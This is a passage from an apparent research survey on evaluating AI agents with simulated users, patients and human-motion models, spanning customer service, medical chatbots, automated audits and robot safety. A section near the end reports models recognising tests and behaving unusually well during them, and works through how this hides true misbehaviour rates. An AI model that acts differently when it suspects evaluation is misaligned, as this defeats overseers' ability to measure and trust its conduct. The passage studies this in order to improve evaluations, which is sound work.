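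The people in both studies were also playing customers from a script, with no real money or flight to lose. Some of the mistakes that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to customers may have come from misreading the script, which a real customer doesn't have. Real customers may also be angrier, less sure what they want, or quicker to give up. The difference between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger or smaller than either study found.

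In the larger study, GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for effort and faithful role-play, and the researchers kept only those that passed. A researcher also assessed a sample of 51 conversations and judged 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. If GPT-5 tended to reject careless or uncooperative participants, those who remained would have resembled simulated customers more than the full group did.

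Neither study tested coding, research or medicine, where researchers use simulated patients to test chatbots.

### Simulators built to behave like people

Google Research's *ConvApparel* explains that most language models are poor at playing impatient or confused customers because they are trained to be helpful assistants. To avoid this problem, UserLM-8B was trained on the user's side of conversations, but its index on τ-bench was only 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details as people's did. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated instructions.

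Another approach is to give a general model a description of a particular person. SimulatorArena used 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on mathematics or writing. It showed that simulators with such profiles agreed better with people's ratings than simulators without them.

Zhu and colleagues made 7,275 profiles from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each pairs instructions with quotations from the user, such as an instruction to hesitate with "hmm" and two messages in which the user did so. The quotations show the model how strongly to follow each instruction, which helps because models can exaggerate an instruction given without examples. When instructed in τ-bench to play an "extremely distraught" customer, Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was upset.

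To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 of the original conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched in technical knowledge, personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing. The overall match rate rose from 24.2 percent without profiles to 45.3 percent with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93 percent of the time either way, while the average for the other four rose from about 7 to 33 percent.

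On τ-bench, adding profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3 across the six models that played the customer. Zhu and colleagues describe the profiles as a realistic stress test, but they didn't run these tasks with people and they assigned the profiles to tasks at random, so the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate.

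The *MIMESIS* simulator, introduced earlier as a training partner, also learns from what users were thinking. It was trained first on ordinary conversations, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Before each message, it writes a private thought that the agent doesn't see.

This simulator had a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 also played the customer. It scored 80.2 on a version of the User-Sim Index without the ratings, while groups of people scored 91.8 when compared with each other. Another purpose-built model, Osim-8B, scored 80.4. The newer general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 still scored lower, between 69.3 and 76.7.

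The success rates need more caution because the simulated and human results may come from different agents. *MIMESIS* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 percent of conversations with the three general models, compared with 63.6 percent with people. But the larger human study also measured 63.6 percent, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reuses that figure, part of the difference could be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and the calibration errors would be affected too. A simulator that makes GPT-5.5 fail as often as GPT-5.2 did with people might be too difficult.

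A simulated user can converse realistically and still produce unrealistic benchmark results. In the *MIMESIS* tests, Claude Opus 5 matched the users in Zhu and colleagues' conversations best of the three general models, at 80.6 percent, but it had the largest calibration error of the three on τ-bench.

### Planting faults in a simulated user

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of realism can detect a bad simulator. They simulated the users from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things such as web apps and games, then introduced ten faults into the simulated users, one at a time. For example, one simulated user approved broken work, another pursued a different goal, and another favoured a particular agent.

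Sets of measures adapted from four earlier studies detected at most six of the faults. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four sets detected favouritism towards one agent, although this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some measures gave higher scores to users who accepted broken work.

Zhou and colleagues built a new set of measures that detected all ten faults. The same team designed both the measures and the faults, so this test was less independent than the tests of the other measures. One of the new measures, a comparison of average behaviour, missed the fault that made simulated users stop too early. The normal simulated users sent more messages than real people, so cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic. A different measure, which checked whether users kept to their requirements, detected this fault.

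The researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from SimulatorArena produced the ranking of agents closest to the ranking based on real users' reactions, while a simulator with detailed user profiles behaved most like the real users. Teams might therefore choose one simulator to rank agents and another to study how users behave.

### When changing the agent changes the customer

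Comparing two agents with the same simulated user may be unfair because changing the agent can also change who the simulated user is, an effect called user drift. If the instructions describe only the task, the language model has to fill in the rest of the person, and it can base those details on the agent's messages. For example, it may simulate an expert if the agent uses technical terms, or a beginner if the agent explains everything.

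Suppose half of real customers are experts. Two agents are equally good, and each succeeds with 80 percent of experts and 40 percent of beginners, so each would succeed with 60 percent of real customers. In simulation, the technical agent gets experts 70 percent of the time and the other agent gets them 30 percent of the time. Their success rates are then

technical agent: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68,

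other agent: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The technical agent wrongly looks 16 points better, and running more simulations would only make that result look more certain. A good simulator should still make users impatient when the agent is rude, as real people would be. But the agent's wording can't change a customer's age or how much the customer knew before the conversation.

Designers can reduce drift by fixing such traits in advance and checking that they stay the same with every agent. Profiles help with this, but they can also fix behaviour that should depend on the agent. If a real user was annoyed by a bad agent, a profile based on that conversation may describe an irritable person, and the simulated user will then complain to a good agent too. This was one of the ten faults that Zhou and colleagues planted. Adding traits can also worsen calibration. When Seshadri and colleagues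 gave the simulated customer an Indian name and city, its calibration to Indian participants improved by 7.9 points, but when they gave it a Kenyan name and city, its calibration to Kenyan participants worsened by 8.6 points.

### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are fast and cheap. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, the 495 conversations in the larger study would take people between 70 and 85 hours, and a developer would have to pay for that time again for every new version of the agent. Simulations can run overnight, and developers can repeat them with the same model and prompt after each change, whereas people who have already done a task can't come to it fresh.

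The larger study's researchers defend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, which only require ranking the agents correctly. Neither human study tested such rankings, because each had people talk to only one agent. The larger study repeated five of its simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the five simulators by realism hardly changed. This is evidence that the index is stable, but it doesn't show that simulated customers rank agents correctly.

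A ranking is most likely to be wrong when the agents differ in a skill that simulated users don't require. If simulated customers give every detail in their first message, an agent that asks good questions has no advantage over one that never asks any. The researchers therefore recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with the agents to see whether the simulated ranking holds. Developers can also use the results to correct simulated scores.

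Simulated users are more reliable for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If an agent wrongly cancels four reservations after a terse but plausible message from a simulated customer, developers can fix that fault without knowing how many real customers write that way. But if the simulated customers are all polite and thorough, developers learn little about how the agent will respond to terse ones, even from 10,000 conversations without that fault.

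## Simulated patients and users in safety tests

Patients can come away from a medical chatbot with the wrong answer even when the chatbot is able to give the right one. Exam questions don't test for this, so developers also have chatbots talk to simulated patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same scenarios to language models, to members of the public who consulted those models, and to simulated patients.

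### The trial with people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if any of them was on the doctors' list.

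When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. Consulting the models made people worse at naming a relevant condition, since the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The control group chose the right action about as often as people who used the models.

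### Where the right answer got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with people. So about a quarter of the correct answers were lost because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another third were lost because the chatbot mentioned one but the person left it out of their final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

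The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more details. One recommended the Australian emergency number to a British participant. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was finally told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were on the doctors' list. People named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were on the list, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

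### The same experiment with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. They adapted this prompt from earlier research that they considered the state of the art. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in total.

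| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

A developer who relied on the simulation could have concluded the opposite of what the trial found. The odds ratio implies that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48 percent of cases. Simulated patients using a chatbot scored well above that figure, while real people using one scored below it.

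The simulated patients also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients using GPT-4o did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, people using it did only about 10 points better on average. The figure was about 9 points for Llama 3 and 6 for Command R+, with wide margins of error.

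The simulation may have ranked the scenarios better than this suggests. Almost all the simulated scores were 0 or 100 percent, so people's less extreme scores would have varied less between scenarios even if the order had been the same. But for naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship to people's scores. The prompt made GPT-4o perform worse than it does when it answers for itself, but not on the scenarios where people performed worse.

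The trial also has limits. The participants weren't ill, so they had to describe symptoms they had read about. A real patient might describe the pain better, or be too frightened to describe it well. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but these models already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given all the facts. Most of the room for improvement is in asking better questions and explaining the answers more clearly.

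### Later trials with patients

AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, tries to do both. It leads the interview, chooses its questions based on the diagnoses it is considering, and summarises what the patient has told it so that the patient can correct any mistakes. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a version based on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent-care appointment. In 90 percent of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later. Evaluators who didn't know whether they were judging AMIE's work or a clinician's rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but found its treatment plans less practical and less cost-effective.

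This is encouraging, especially as the developers had tuned AMIE partly on simulated patients. But the study had no control group, and the researchers scored AMIE's list rather than what patients understood from it. The clinicians received AMIE's conversation before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental-health complaints. A doctor watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent of conversations needing to be stopped.

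*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in two Chinese hospitals. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a report. Patients who used the chatbot on their own had 28.7 percent shorter consultations (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4) and found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The patients knew which group they were in, and the trial did not measure whether their health improved.

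In both studies a doctor made the decisions, so patients didn't have to pick the right suggestion from a list, the step where Bean's participants lost the most correct answers. But involving a doctor doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients, in which clinicians with help from a language model did not have a significantly lower rate of treatment failure than clinicians without it. None of these trials used a model released in 2026.

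### A simulation that doubled the effect

Another Chinese trial allows a direct comparison between simulated and real patients. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short training videos help people to consult a chatbot. A panel read the conversations and scored each patient's awareness of their own health needs. The training raised the score by 1.25 points with simulated patients, but by only 0.61 points, from 2.34 to 2.95, with 2,113 real participants. Even among real participants aged 40 and over, who benefited more than younger ones, the gain was only 0.76 points.

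The simulated patients probably learned too well because the researchers gave them the content of the videos as structured data. Real participants could ignore or forget the videos, and nobody monitored whether they watched. The researchers had used the simulation to plan a trial with 1,200 participants, but after enrolling 500, they raised the target to 2,000 because the simulated patients' scores had been inflated.

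Language models often exaggerate effects when they stand in for people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a replication of 156 psychological experiments in which language models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in people. A safety feature, such as a warning message, that looks very effective with simulated users may therefore be much less effective with real ones.

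### What clinicians can check

Five clinicians had approved all 1,200 patient profiles in Li and colleagues' simulation. Tao and colleagues also had five clinicians approve their simulated patients, which a language model had written based on real cases. Clinicians can judge whether a set of symptoms is plausible, but they can't easily predict how much a patient will learn from a video. Only a comparison with real people showed that the simulated effect was too large.

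Clinical checks are still worthwhile. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 clinical cases as messages that a patient might send, and instructed it not to add or remove any fact. A physician nevertheless rejected eight of the rewrites, four because they made the problem sound less urgent. Without this check, a chatbot that responded sensibly to a milder message could have been marked wrong.

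Physicians can also write simulated patients who are less helpful. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four physician-written conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger only later. These traits include the most common problem in Bean's conversations, but four cases can't show how often real patients write this way.

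Tests with simulated patients often include far more conversations than tests with real patients. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed medical flowcharts with 99.1 percent accuracy across 37,200 simulated conversations. But a chatbot can follow a flowchart perfectly and still reach the wrong endpoint because the patient misunderstood a question.

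Researchers can also use simulated patients to compare chatbots with doctors. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 27 percent for the models, and needed 40 percent fewer turns. The paper recommends running such tests before expensive studies with people.

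### How the test format changes the result

A test's format can affect its results as much as its simulated patients do. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, if the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

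Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the 52 percent comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions. The instructions also told the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask questions. The researchers ran one version of each case on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17 percent of answers with the original format. When they received a patient-style message instead, they did so in 50 percent of answers if they could answer freely and 21 percent if they had to answer with a letter.

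The higher figure is partly due to scoring. Every free answer that counted as an underestimate had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many free answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they had a particular symptom. A real patient could have replied that they had it, but the test ended after one message. A simulated patient could also reply, but the result would then depend on whether it replied as a real patient would.

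### Users in distress

Simulated users are especially useful in mental health, because researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* cites OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that 1.2 million users a week told ChatGPT they were thinking about suicide. If a chatbot responded badly to one in a thousand of them, it would fail 1,200 people every week. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 conversations without a failure, which is practical only with simulated users.

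The test of ChatGPT Health included clinician-written messages about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot showed its crisis message unpredictably, and more often when the person described no specific method than when they described one. A clinician would want roughly the reverse, because a specific method usually indicates greater danger.

Tests that use a single message can't reveal problems that develop over a conversation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compares chatbots on their response to one message, but a delusion may grow over weeks as the chatbot keeps agreeing with it. Testing for this requires a simulated user that reacts to each reply, so its designer must decide how firmly the user holds the belief and how much the chatbot's agreement strengthens it. If the simulated user gives up the belief at the first objection, a chatbot that objects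 once and then gives in will pass, though a more persistent user would expose the problem.

Little data exists on which to base these reactions. Clinicians know how delusional patients talk to doctors, but they have less experience of how such patients talk to a machine that is always available and rarely disagrees. Records of real conversations would help, but they are private and show only how users reacted to the chatbot they were using.

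### One model plays the user for another

In an automated audit, one language model plays the user and tries to get another to misbehave, and usually a third scores the conversation. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the model will help hide a fraud. The auditing model then invents the user, the messages and the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use.

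An auditing model can test many situations with little effort and probe further when it finds a weakness. But the users it simulates were not chosen to represent real users, so the share of audits in which the tested model misbehaves is not an estimate of how often it will misbehave in use.

The scoring also needs checking. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, two language models disagreed about 11.5 percent of the free answers they judged. A physician then rejudged 15 difficult answers. The physician agreed with at least one of the two models every time about what the chatbot had literally recommended, but the physician's own opinion of the right advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. Language models may therefore be fairly good at reporting what a chatbot said, but even doctors may disagree about the standard the models apply.

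### When a model recognises the test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Unrealistic simulated users make tests easier to recognise. In the customer-service study described earlier, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. If the length of each message were independent, GPT-4o would be (0.99/0.71)¹⁰, or about 28, times as likely as a person to send ten longer messages in a row. Some people always write at length, so message length is weaker evidence than this suggests, but a model can combine it with other clues, such as unusual politeness or a story that is too neat.

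Suppose that a model recognises a share q of simulated conversations as tests. It misbehaves at rate g in those and at rate f in the others. The test then measures

(1 − q) × f + q × g.

If q is 0.8, f is 2 percent and g is 0.1 percent, the measured rate is 0.48 percent. If the model treats real users like the simulated ones it takes to be real, the true rate is 2 percent, about four times as high. Dropping the conversations in which the model mentions a test reduces this gap only a little if the model usually doesn't mention the tests it recognises. If it mentions the test in a quarter of the cases it recognises, the rate in the remaining conversations is only 0.58 percent.

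Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in about 13 percent of automated audit conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. It generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its scores, although suppressing such signals may also change other things about a model.

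A model that recognises a simulated user could also look worse than it is, if it treats the conversation as fiction and plays along with a harmful request. A model that has learned to expect tests might mistake a real person's emergency for one and not take it seriously.

Developers can make simulated users harder to recognise by giving them spelling mistakes, short replies and incomplete stories, or by basing them on real conversations. Developers of medical chatbots could use the participants' conversations that Bean and colleagues have published. These changes also make the simulated users better models of people, if the mistakes and omissions occur as often as in real conversations. But if a model stops mentioning tests, developers can't tell from its messages alone whether it has stopped noticing them or only stopped saying so.

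## Making a guarantee depend less on the human model

Engineers can choose guarantees that still hold when the human model has some errors. They can plan for a whole set of behaviours instead of one, allow a range for each probability, check the model against people's behaviour while the system runs, or correct simulated results with data from a sample of real people. Each of these methods has a drawback: the machine may stop more often, the guaranteed failure rate may be higher, or somebody may have to pay for human trials.

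### Everywhere a person could be

A robot arm that relies on a prediction of where a worker's hand will go can hit the worker if the prediction is wrong. Its designers can instead assume only that the hand won't move faster than some limit v, and program the arm to keep clear of everywhere the hand could be. Under this assumption, after t seconds the hand is within a distance v × t of its last measured position. This region is called the hand's reachable set. The ACAS X game similarly allows the other aircraft's pilot any manoeuvre within stated limits.

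The usual limits come from ISO 13855, an international standard for placing safeguards around machinery. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives them as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for hands and arms. The required distance is

S = K × T + allowances,

where K is the approach speed and T is the time the whole system takes to respond and stop. The allowances cover things like reaching over a barrier and measurement error. If a machine takes half a second to stop, it must start stopping when a walking person is still at least 0.8 metres away. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid robot may be walking towards the person too, in which case the designer has to add the two speeds.

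Even this cautious set leaves out some real behaviour. ISO (2010) describes that edition's speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but adds that the standard doesn't consider running, jumping or falling.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) builds reachable sets into the control software of a robot arm. Before each small movement, the software plans that movement followed by an emergency stop, and calculates everywhere the person's body could be before the arm has stopped. If the arm and the person can't come into contact in that time, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest, it always has such a stop available.

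The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts, and simulated the arm's movements beside them under several safety rules. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that never slows down.

| Safety rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if any part of the body is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
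| Stop only if the person could reach the arm before it has stopped | 59.2% |
| The same, but allow contact with too little energy to injure | 92.6% |

The fixed zone is safe but almost useless for shared work, because it stops the arm whenever someone is nearby, whatever the arm is doing. The second rule allows much more movement with the same speed limit for people. The third gains its advantage by changing the definition of harm. It also needs further assumptions, including one about how much energy injures each part of the body and another that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. The real arm was switched off in the recordings, but the second and third rules gave similar results when people worked beside a moving one.

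Extending the set to people who run would undo much of this gain. In 0.3 seconds, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second can cover 0.48 metres, but a person running at 4 metres per second can cover 1.2 metres, so the arm would probably have to stop for almost anyone working at the same table.

### Checking that people stay inside the set

Recordings of people can show that a model's set of possible behaviours is too small. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every moment, its reachable set contains everything the real system could do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that safety results then carry over from the model to the real system, but that a finite number of recordings can confirm conformance only for the recorded cases.

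Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, also bound the probability that new behaviour will fall outside the set. Their method starts with an ordinary model, adds just enough uncertainty to cover every recording, and derives the bound from the number of recordings and the complexity of the fit. The bound holds for any distribution of behaviour, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the recordings. They tested the method on two simulated systems and an industrial robot. People would be a harder case, since they change their habits and differ from one another.

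Other researchers have learned smaller sets from human movement. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds and estimates its own uncertainty. The researchers compared the predictions with separate recordings, then made each joint's set large enough to contain 99.99 percent of the recorded positions. The median set had a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 for sets based on a speed limit of 2 metres per second.

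The smaller sets should let a robot work closer to people, but in tests, joints were outside them 1.6 times in 10,000, about 32 times as often as with the speed limit. Most of these failed predictions would not cause a collision, because the person is usually out of the robot's way. The researchers placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot and calculated, with 99.999 percent confidence, a rate of at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours. That is just below the usual limit of one per million hours for collaborative robots.

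Thumm and colleagues state that this figure applies only to their test distribution. All the test recordings came from one person and all the calibration recordings from another. The researchers also removed test data with movements faster than 2 metres per second, so the test can't show how often people exceed the limit. Replacing the speed limit with learned sets therefore makes the guarantee depend more on whose movements are in the data.

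### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A set of possible behaviours has no probabilities, so it can't show that a bad outcome is rare. Engineers who need a failure rate can give each probability in the human model a range and calculate the worst case. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) justifies using ranges on the grounds that exact probabilities are often impossible to determine and verification results can be highly sensitive to them.

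The model checker PRISM can do the calculation. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) shows how to write a step that leads from state 1 to state 2 with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and otherwise stays in state 1. Suppose state 1 is an unanswered alarm and state 2 an answered one. If a nurse answers each alarm with a probability of exactly 0.9, the probability that three alarms in a row go unanswered is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. With the range of 0.85 to 0.95, that probability is at most 0.15³, or about 0.34 percent. The guaranteed figure is more than three times as high, but it holds for every nurse whose response rate is in the range, so a hospital that can accept 0.5 percent doesn't need to know the exact rate.

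Whether a probability range includes zero can matter more than its width. If the nurse answers each alarm with a probability of at least 0.01, a repeating alarm will eventually get an answer. If the range starts at zero, the worst case is a nurse who never answers, however often the alarm repeats. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that ranges including zero also require different verification methods, because checking the model becomes more like a game against an opponent.

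Ranges don't help with behaviour that is missing from the model. If nurses can also switch the alarm off, the model needs a third state. Suppose a nurse does this for at most 2 percent of alarms and still answers at least 85 percent of the time. The worst-case probability that nobody answers any of three alarms then rises from 0.34 percent to 2.5 percent, because switching off the first alarm also silences the next two.

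The worst case may also be behaviour that no real person would show, because the calculation can use a different value from the range at every step. Suppose harm occurs only if a nurse answers one alarm and misses the next. A nurse with a fixed response rate between 0.85 and 0.95 does this at most 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75 percent of the time. If the calculation uses 0.95 for the first alarm and 0.85 for the second, it gets 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25 percent. This higher figure is too pessimistic for a nurse with a fixed rate, but it covers one whose attention varies during a shift. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes parametric models, which can link such probabilities so that the same rate applies throughout.

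Estimating a narrow range takes more data than estimating a wide one. If nurses answer 90 percent of alarms, an engineer needs to observe about 140 alarms to get a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.95. If a model has 20 such ranges, each estimated separately, the probability that at least one does not contain the true value is about 64 percent. The engineer therefore has to widen each range or collect more data before claiming 95 percent confidence in the final result.

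### Noticing when people stop fitting the model

A system can also check its human model while it runs. TCAS does this in a simple way by comparing an aircraft's actual motion with the advisory it issued. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a more general method for a small quadcopter drone flying near a walking person.

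The drone predicts the person's path with the Boltzmann formula, assuming that the person is heading for a known goal and usually takes the most direct route. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well this model currently fits, rather than how rational the person is. The forecast is a narrow path to the goal when β is high, but it spreads out as β nears zero, because every direction becomes about equally likely. The drone then has to keep further away.

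The drone considers about ten values of β and gives each a probability, b(β). After observing a step u, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | β) × b(β) / (sum of P(u | β′) × b(β′) over every β′).

Values of β become more probable if they made the observed step likely. If the person walks round a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, the steps to the side are unlikely under a high β, so low values become more probable and the forecast widens.

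This takes time. Suppose the drone considers only two values of β, and that a sideways step has a probability of 0.02 under the high value and 0.125 under the low one. Each sideways step then divides the odds in favour of the high value by 6.25. If the person has walked predictably for long enough that the odds are 999 to 1, sideways steps at the next four updates reduce them to 160, 26, 4.1 and finally 0.65 to 1, so the low value becomes more likely only after the fourth update. At five updates a second, that takes 0.8 seconds, in which someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 0.8 metres. The forecast starts to widen earlier because it averages over both values, but a long period of predictable behaviour still makes the drone slower to react.

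Between updates, Fisac and colleagues move the probabilities slightly towards equality. Old observations then count for less, which shortens this delay. In the example, moving 5 percent of the probability each time would cut the delay from four updates to two. But the drone would never become fully confident, even when the person is behaving exactly as predicted.

The tests of the method used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated drone. When people walked round the spill, the drone that updated its confidence generally kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that the drone didn't know about, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, so the tests don't show how people and the drone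 would affect each other.

The drone's planner accepts a path if the estimated probability of a collision is below 1 percent. To save time, it uses the highest probability at any single moment instead of the probability for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but expect frequent replanning to make up for it. Even the widest forecast assumes that people choose directions at random, so it underestimates the danger from someone who deliberately walks towards the drone. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) instead treats prediction as a problem of reachable sets, and reports that its forecasts are more robust when the human model is wrong.

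Monitoring works only if people show signs of departing from the model before they cause harm. A walker takes several steps before reaching the drone, but someone using a coding agent might approve a dangerous command with a single click. In that case, the system needs some other protection against the first mistake.

### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Engineers can reduce errors in a simulated failure rate by running some of the same tasks with real people. The corrected estimate is

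simulated average over all tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) over the paired tasks.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The second term removes the simulator's average error, whatever caused it, provided the paired tasks are a random sample and the participants represent the eventual users. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) favours using simulated people this way, to reduce the number of human participants rather than replace them.

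Suppose an AI agent fails in 2 percent of 5,000 simulated runs. On 200 tasks run with both people and the simulator, it fails 12 times with people and 4 times with the simulator. Its failure rate on these tasks is therefore (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points, higher with people. Adding this difference to the 2 percent from the simulated runs gives a corrected estimate of 6 percent.

The correction removed a large error, raising the estimate from the simulation's 2 percent to 6 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of 3.4 points. But the 200 human runs alone also give 6 percent, with a margin of 3.3 points. The 5,000 simulated runs added no precision because the simulator mostly fails on different tasks from people.

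The correction helps if the difference between human and simulated results varies less from task to task than the human results do. If all four of the simulator's failures had been on tasks where the agent also failed with people, the margin would have been 2.7 points. Getting that margin without a simulator would take about 290 human runs, so the simulation would have saved about 90 of them. An engineer can't use the User-Sim Index to predict whether the correction will help, because the index compares averages over many tasks.

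Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested paired correction on robots that pick up objects. They ran 60 trials both in reality and in simulation, then added hundreds more in simulation. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, by more than 20 percent when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was about −0.05. Adding simulations helped only up to a point, because it did not remove the uncertainty in the paired differences. These simulators modelled objects and cameras, so the reduction with simulated people could be quite different.

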